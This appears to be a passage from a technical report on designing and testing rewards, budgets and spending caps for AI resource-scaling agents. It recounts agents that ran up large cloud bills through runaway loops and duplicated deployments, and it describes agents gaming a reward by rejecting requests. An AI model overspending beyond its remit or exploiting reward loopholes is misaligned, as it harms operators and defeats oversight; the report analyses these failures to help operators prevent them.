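Without scored examples of past decisions, the model had only its instructions and the current measurements. Latency was 17% higher than in the full system, so the examples seem to have helped. With cost-focused weights, latency was 27% higher than in the full system. A model that learns from badly weighted scores may therefore serve users worse than one that gets no scores. Three runs are too few to be sure, and the comparison leaves out spending, so we can't tell how much money the cost-focused version saved or how much the bonus wasted.

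In the main tests, on four pipelines with three traffic patterns each, the full SAIR system had the lowest P99 latency every time. Its effective cost was up to 97% lower than a competing autoscaler's. The largest saving was in text generation under rising load, where SAIR cost $0.007 per thousand requests and a latency-threshold rule cost $0.263, but a fixed allocation cost only $0.012. Against the cheapest alternative in each test, SAIR's saving ranged from nothing to 57%. All four alternatives were fixed allocations or rule-based autoscalers, so the tests don't show how SAIR compares with a trained agent.

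"Effective cost" charges only for the share of each GPU that the pipeline is allowed to use. If SAIR limits the pipeline to 30% of each of two GPUs, it is charged for 0.6 of a GPU, although an operator who rents both pays for two. Su and colleagues say that savings are smaller when no other work shares the GPUs. Their formula also leaves out the cost of running the language model, which makes up to 2,880 decisions a day. At a cent per decision, that would add almost $29 a day, which is a lot for a small service.

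### Budgets as plain instructions

A budget can be set in the prompt without a reward formula, but the agent must be able to track how much is left. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that giving web-search agents a larger allowance of tool calls did not by itself improve their performance, which tended to level off well before they had used the allowance. The paper adds a running count of calls used and remaining to the prompt, so that the agent can search widely while it has plenty left and concentrate on its best lead as they run out.

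The same count can help a resource-scaling agent avoid overspending if the count is up to date. AWS's billing data arrive too late for this, but its activity log records the creation of a machine within minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). The software that runs the agent can therefore estimate spending from the log and AWS's list prices, and put the total in the agent's prompt.

A budget given as text is easy to change from one task to the next, unlike a trained habit. But a model may misread the budget or put finishing the task ahead of staying within it.

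### Agents that ran up bills

Several costly failures in 2026 involved agents that could spend money. There is no evidence that a badly set training penalty caused any of them. In each case, the problem seems to have been that cost had no effect on what the agent did while it was working.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes how companies now let agents call paid services and change production systems by themselves. In one of its case studies, recounted in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

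Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that the agent was meant to resolve discrepancies in a financial-services company's ledger. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record.

The calls cost about $3.30 each, and the agent made more than four a second. Even a rough price would have made most of them unattractive. If fixing the record was worth $100 and each new attempt had a 1% chance of working, an attempt was worth $1, less than a third of its cost. A length penalty in training would not necessarily have taught the agent this, because Arora and Zanette's formula gives a failed task zero whether the agent tries once or 15,000 times. A spending limit of $100 would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, or roughly seven seconds.

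The other well-known case is closer to autoscaling, because the agent rented the machines itself. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent that tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network that imitates the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, the agent asked the administrators to register it so it could build an index of the network. It said its user had set a deadline of the following week, when its AWS access key would expire. The operator shut the agent down after about a day and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

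According to Kelly, the operator blamed repeated deployments of the same template, a file from which AWS creates a whole set of machines and related services. Each repeat duplicated what was already running. The agent had a task and a deadline, but apparently nothing to discourage it from creating a second set of machines. A charge per machine, or a list in the prompt of what was already running, could have discouraged the duplicates.

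The evidence for this case is weaker than for the first. Kelly points out that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. The operator also asked for donations when announcing the bill, and later said AWS had reduced it to $1,894. Some DN42 participants provoked the agent, so its behaviour may not be typical of an agent left to its task.

An unenforced budget doesn't prevent such losses. *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (Jacobs) describes internal Amazon discussions that the Financial Times reviewed. One project, which used a Claude model to match author information with product listings, exceeded its budget by 860%, and nobody noticed for five months. The overrun implies an original budget of just under $190,000. A financial audit tool caused $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a logistics project ran up another $134,000 before anyone caught the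 problem more than two weeks later. Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples. Its engineers are now working on automatic usage limits and better real-time tracking of spending.

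## How can operators test a reward before and after deployment?

When a scaling agent overspends or gives its service too few resources, either the reward is wrong or training failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. These two faults can produce the same behaviour but need different fixes. An operator who changes a sound reward to fix a training fault may make the reward wrong and leave the training fault in place.

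When an agent behaves badly, operators can often use a short calculation to determine whether the problem is the reward or the training. They take the behaviour they would have preferred on the same traffic and calculate its reward. If that is higher than the agent's reward, training failed to find a better policy. If it is lower, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and further training won't help.

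In the earlier replica table with w at 0.01, four replicas score −0.05 per step and six score −0.0605, so an agent that settles on six has been badly trained. If it settles on four but the operator wanted six, training worked and w is too high. The calculation can't prove that a reward is sound, because a policy nobody considered may score higher than both and behave worse.

### Six algorithms and one reward

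Zhang and colleagues provide a good example of this test. In their benchmark, RLScale-Bench, they train six learning algorithms with the same reward, network size and number of steps. The training traffic, called "variable", drifts at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then run the trained agents on that pattern and five others, with five random seeds each, and compare them with a threshold rule that has a 70% CPU target.

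The rule was the cheapest controller on all six patterns among those that kept the service usable. The table compares it with two of the better agents, one trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and the other with SAC (soft actor-critic), and lists their extra costs relative to the rule.

| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: violations | PPO: extra cost | SAC: violations | SAC: extra cost |
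|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% | 0 | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 36% | 0 | 60% |
| Variable | 10.8 | 12.6 | 13% | 1.9 | 28% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 24% | 8.1 | 48% |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 18% | 0 | 30% |
| Sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 43% | 18.9 | 86% |

As described earlier, PPO had far fewer violations than the rule on bursty traffic. Zhang and colleagues claim that learned agents also do better on sudden spikes, but in their results the rule had the fewest violations there.

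On the other five patterns, the rule cost less than PPO and had no more violations, so it would have scored higher on PPO's own reward, even on the variable traffic that PPO trained on. For the same reason, changing w would not fix the problem. The problem is the training, which Zhang and colleagues kept short at 50,000 steps.

The agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that outputs a continuous number, failed much more severely. With every seed, they ended up running a single replica, whatever the traffic. The reward formula rules out an overly strong cost penalty as the cause. It subtracts 0.01 per replica and 1 per violation, so one replica scores −1.01 in a step that violates the SLO, while three replicas that meet it score −0.03. Running one replica instead of three reduces the cost penalty by 0.02 per step, which improves the total reward only if it causes violations in fewer than 2%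 of steps. That was true on constant traffic, where one replica was nearly always enough. On variable traffic, DDPG had more than 60 times as many violations as PPO.

Zhang and colleagues attribute DDPG's poor performance to a mismatch between the algorithm and the task. DDPG's output runs from −1 to 1, and the benchmark converts it into one of five changes to the replica count. Every output between −0.2 and 0.2 means "no change", so adjustments within that range don't affect the reward and give the algorithm nothing to learn from. The researchers add that training may have been too short for this family of algorithms.

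The results for TD3, a close relative of DDPG, support the diagnosis. TD3 averaged 60% of DDPG's violations on each of the five changing patterns, at almost five times the cost. Those averages are consistent with three training runs stuck at one replica and two stuck near the maximum of ten. A reward that penalized cost too heavily would not have produced the two runs near ten.

The paper's absolute costs are as unreliable as its violation counts. Running one replica for 240 steps at the stated $0.01 per step should cost $2.40, but the printed total is $0.0011. The relative costs look more reliable, because the rule ran two to three replicas on average and cost about two to three times as much as DDPG, which ran one.

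### Comparison with a perfect learner

Comparing the agent with a rule-based autoscaler can show that training fell short, but not by how much or what a perfectly trained agent would do. If the system is small enough, the operator can calculate both exactly.

Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, tested rewards for agents that send each incoming task either to one of a few small servers nearby or to a distant cloud. Critical tasks have a tight time limit and others can wait longer, but all compete for the nearby servers. In the smallest system, the operator assigns a loss of 10 to a missed critical task and 2 to a missed analytics task. Golla and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every possible state. It gives the best achievable policy when applied to the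 operator's values, and the policy that a perfect learner would reach when applied to a reward.

One study compared a flat reward, which penalises every miss equally, with rewards that set a separate penalty for each class of task. Penalties of 10 and 2 don't produce the intended ratio of 5, because the reward also adds a bonus of 1 for each task that meets its limit. A miss forfeits that bonus, so it lowers the reward by 11 in one class and 3 in the other, a ratio of 3.7. Penalties of 10.67 and 1.33 restore the ratio to 5. An autoscaler's reward has the same problem if it adds a bonus for meeting the SLO on top of the violation penalty, since w then has to account for both the penalty and the lost bonus.

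The table shows how far each policy's cost, by the operator's values, lies above the optimum. "Trained" means the average of ten PPO agents.

| System | Flat, perfect learner | Flat, trained | Corrected, perfect learner | Corrected, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers, 2 classes | 95% | 117% | 0.0% | 9% |
| 3 servers, 2 classes | 65% | 137% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 3 servers, 3 classes | 116% | 243% | 0.0% | 55% |
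| 4 servers, 3 classes | 118% | 286% | 0.1% | 68% |

With the flat reward in the smallest system, most of the loss comes from the reward, and more training would not remove it. Nearly all of the loss with the corrected reward comes from training. Ten times more training in the largest system didn't help the corrected agents, which ended 75% above the optimum instead of 68%, a difference that could be chance. A fixed rule that reserves certain servers for certain classes, with settings found by an automatic search, beat every agent there at 21% above the optimum.

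These agents comfortably beat a simple rule with access to every time limit, so they would have looked good without a comparison to the optimum. In the largest system, more than 80% of the gap to the optimum came from critical tasks. The agents had learned that critical tasks mattered more but still protected them too little.

An operator can do the same calculation for a single service with up to ten replicas and a few traffic levels. The largest of the four systems has almost four million states and took 0.3 seconds to solve, compared with more than a minute to train one agent. But the result depends on how accurately the model describes the service. When Golla and colleagues changed the smallest system without recalculating, the formerly optimal policy was up to 23% worse than the new optimum. The method also becomes impractical beyond four or five servers, so a large application needs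 a simplified model.

### Ranking example histories

Some errors are visible before any training. The operator collects records of how a service ran, ranks them from best to worst, and checks whether the reward ranks them the same way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

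P counts the pairs of histories that appear in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q counts the pairs that appear in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts those that tie only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose an operator has four one-hour histories with the same traffic and ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The table gives each history's total reward at four spending weights, with a violation charge of 1 and no discounting.

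| History | Replicas | Violations | w = 0.001 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −2.96 | −11.6 | −98 | −962 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −1.44 | −14.4 | −144 | −1,440 |
| C | 3 | 12 | −12.72 | −19.2 | −84 | −732 |
| D | 1 | 240 | −240.24 | −242.4 | −264 | −480 |
| Coefficient | | | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Any weight w between about 0.004 and 0.017 reproduces the operator's ranking of the four histories. The operator can therefore narrow the weight to a factor-of-four range before training an agent.

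The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant. In tasks that run indefinitely, potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as all histories start from the same conditions. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, reinforcement-learning practitioners picked rewards that led to good policies 41% more often with access to the coefficient than with the reward functions alone. The study had only 11 participants, and the task was a small simulated world.

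A few comparisons can reveal that a reward is bad, but they aren't enough to confirm that it is good. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the coefficient predicts which trained agents an AI model that interprets images will prefer in a racing game. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 preferences. Collecting that many is easier when people judge histories two at a time, as in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026).

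Histories recorded from an old autoscaler contain no attempts to game the reward, so the operator has to add some by hand. One could be an hour in which three replicas reject half the requests and answer the rest quickly. If the reward ignores rejected requests, this hour scores −7.2 at a w of 0.01, higher than all four histories in the table. The operator would rank it near the bottom, so comparing the operator's ranking with the reward's exposes the loophole.

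### Finding the point of indifference

A reward can rank ordinary histories correctly but give a rare disaster the wrong penalty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple sanity checks for rewards and found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they examined. One check is to find the point at which a reward makes a risky option and a safe one equally good, so that a person can judge whether the trade is acceptable.

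Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which the reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values rank the outcomes sensibly, but a car that crashes with probability p earns an average of 10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p per trip, which is above zero whenever p is below one in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten therefore earns more than one that stays parked.

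For the online shop, the operator can ask how many violations they would accept in exchange for running one replica fewer for an hour. At a w of 0.01, the saving offsets 2.4 violations, which many operators would accept. At 0.1, it offsets 24, or a tenth of the steps in that hour.

The same weight of 0.01 looks worse for outages. An hour of total failure is 240 violations, which count as much as 24,000 replica-steps, or 100 replica-hours. At $0.12 per replica-hour, the agent gains by accepting an hour-long outage whenever that saves more than $12. If the shop would lose far more than that, lowering the weight is a poor fix because it would also make the agent overspend to prevent single slow steps. A penalty that grows with the length of the outage addresses the problem directly.

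### Retraining at several weights

Operators can use rankings and indifference points to test the formula, but they have to train agents to see how they behave under it. They can train agents at, for example, a tenth, a third, three times and ten times the intended weight, with several seeds each, and plot spending against violations.

These runs can also reveal poor training. If every agent found the best policy for its weight w, spending as the reward measures it would never rise as w rises. If agents trained at 0.03 spend more by this measure than those trained at 0.01, and the gap is larger than the variation between seeds, at least one group is poorly trained. If measured spending falls as w rises but the estimated bill does not, the reward is measuring spending incorrectly.

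Re-scoring finished runs with different reward weights takes less compute than retraining. In the edge-serverless study, Shaikh and colleagues recalculated rewards with each weight 50% higher or lower, and then with all four weights varied together in 81 combinations. Their agent stayed ahead every time, by at least 0.067. This shows that the ranking of those finished policies doesn't depend on the exact weights, but not how agents would behave if they were trained with different ones.

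In the replica table, an agent trained at w = 0.01 runs four replicas. When this agent and a six-replica agent are both re-scored at w = 0.1, the four-replica agent still ranks higher, with −0.41 per step against −0.60. But re-scoring these two runs can't show that an agent retrained at w = 0.1 would run three replicas, scoring −0.35 per step and having five times as many violations.

### The first weeks on live traffic

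Training on a live service is expensive whatever the reward. Qiu and colleagues ran FIRM's learning agent on 16 kinds of cloud workload and compared it with Kubernetes' rule-based autoscalers. The agent trains in episodes of 100 decisions.

| Training episodes | Violations compared with the rules | CPU utilisation compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 times as many | 32% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 times | 43% lower |
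| 201–300 | 12.7 times | 22% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 times | 10% lower |

The rules had five violations per 100 episodes, so the new agent had about 280. It was also worse on utilisation, which means it gave services too little capacity at some times and too much at others. A wrong weight on the cost penalty usually improves one side of the trade-off at the expense of the other. This agent was worse on both, which suggests a different problem, but an operator who saw only the violations might lower the cost penalty.

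Trained agents can perform worse when the service changes. When Qiu and colleagues moved agents to different applications, the reward per episode fell by 45.6% on average, and recovery took about 230 episodes of retraining. Smaller changes lowered the reward less. A switch from low to high traffic reduced it by 21.8% and required about 107 episodes of retraining, and larger files reduced it by 12.8%.

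AWARE reduces the early losses by letting rule-based autoscalers make the decisions at first. The agent learns from records of those decisions and takes over once the average reward reaches a threshold. Over the whole of training, AWARE had 16.9 times fewer violations and 47.5% higher CPU utilisation than an agent that learned on the live service from the start. The agent never took over if the threshold was higher than the reward the rules could earn, and a very low threshold removed the protection. An operator who copies the design should make sure that the average reflects the agent's decisions, because a high reward earned by the rules is not evidence that the agent performs well.

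After the handover, AWARE restarts training when recent rewards become too low or too variable. In tests with changing workloads, this led to 3.1 times fewer violations than leaving the agent unchanged. But monitoring the reward is a poor way to detect flaws in the reward itself. An agent that has found a loophole earns a steady, high reward, so it never triggers retraining. Growing traffic can also cause false alarms. If the shop needs six replicas instead of four, the reward falls by 0.02 per step at a w of 0.01, even if the agent does everything right. Operators can tell whether harder traffic or a worse agent lowered the reward by calculating what a rule-based autoscaler would have earned on the same traffic.

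### Separate records and the real bill

A total reward can stay constant while its parts change. With four replicas and violations in 1% of steps, the capacity term is −0.04 and the violation term is −0.01. With three replicas and violations in 2% of steps, the terms are −0.03 and −0.02. Both totals are −0.05, but users experience twice as many violations with three replicas. Operators should therefore log each term separately, along with its current weight.

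Operators should also log the raw measurements, because a reward term alone may not show what happened. For example, the efficiency score of Shaikh and colleagues can be high at very different levels of spending. Operators could tell these cases apart from the replica-steps, machine sizes and numbers of accepted, rejected and failed requests.

The cloud bill arrives too late to train on, but it is the best check on the spending term because the provider calculates it independently. Suppose the log shows 3,000 replica-hours in a month at a list price of $0.12 each, so the bill should be $360. If it is $540, and bills were already 50% above estimates before the agent took over, the list price probably leaves out a fee. If the gap appeared only after the agent took over, work may have moved to resources not included in the reward. Splitting the bill by service and machine type helps to find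 them.

A lower bill doesn't prove that the agent saved money, because traffic may have fallen or requests may have failed. Dividing the bill by the number of successful requests corrects for both, but only roughly, because fixed costs are spread over fewer requests when traffic is low. Operators can get a fairer comparison by running the old autoscaler on part of the traffic or in alternate weeks.

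### Hard caps and what they can break

Tests and logs may miss a fault, and an agent can spend a great deal before anyone reads the logs. A hard cap limits the damage because it doesn't depend on the reward. The simplest is a maximum replica count. A more flexible option is an action validator, a separate program that checks every proposed action and trims or rejects any that breaks a fixed rule.

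Zhang and colleagues limit every controller to between one and ten replicas and to a change of at most two per step. With replicas at $0.12 an hour, the most a controller can spend in a day is $28.80. If the agent can also choose the large replicas at $0.48, that maximum rises to $115.20, so a cap on hourly spending is safer than a cap on the number of replicas.

Too low a cap causes the outages that the agent is supposed to prevent. In the benchmark's model, ten replicas are fully busy at about 1,360 requests a minute. That is two and a half times the shop's evening peak, but a successful advertisement could bring in more traffic than that, and the agent could not add replicas to handle it. Shaikh and colleagues based their maximum of 100 replicas on the heaviest peak in the test traffic across all their random seeds. They note that a limit based only on their original, lighter traffic would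 have left the agent too little room to scale.

Monthly spending caps can do more harm, depending on what happens when the money runs out. Suppose the shop has $500 a month and a faulty agent runs ten replicas around the clock. The money runs out on day 18, and a cap that shuts everything down takes the shop offline for the rest of the month. If the validator reserves enough to run three replicas until the end of the month, at $8.64 a day, it has to cut the agent back to three replicas on day 12. The shop is then slow in the evenings but stays online. Programs that store data need further protection, because deleting a machine to save money may delete the only copy of the data.

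Caps also affect learning. Suppose the agent requests two more replicas and the validator rejects the request, but the training record still contains it. The agent then learns that adding replicas doesn't help during an overload. The record should contain the action that took effect, and the agent should be able to observe how much further it can scale before reaching the cap. Training with the deployment validator prevents the agent from encountering it for the first time during a real surge.

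A validator doesn't correct a bad reward's influence on choices among the actions it allows. Golla and colleagues rebuilt a published design that blocks placing a task on a nearby server if the task is predicted to miss its time limit. The design also raises its penalties during training until each class meets a target. No policy could meet both targets, so the penalties kept rising and drew closer together, and the agents ended up 38% to 47% above the optimum. Agents with fixed penalties for each class and no blocking ended up 11% above it.

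Operators should log and count blocked actions, because they can reveal faults that don't show up on the bill. If an agent requests 200 replicas every few minutes but a cap limits it to ten, the bill looks normal. The fault becomes expensive if someone later raises the cap for a busy season. After repeated refusals, a validator can hand control to a rule-based autoscaler and alert a person. The handover has to leave running replicas in place, or the service will already be short of capacity when the autoscaler takes over.
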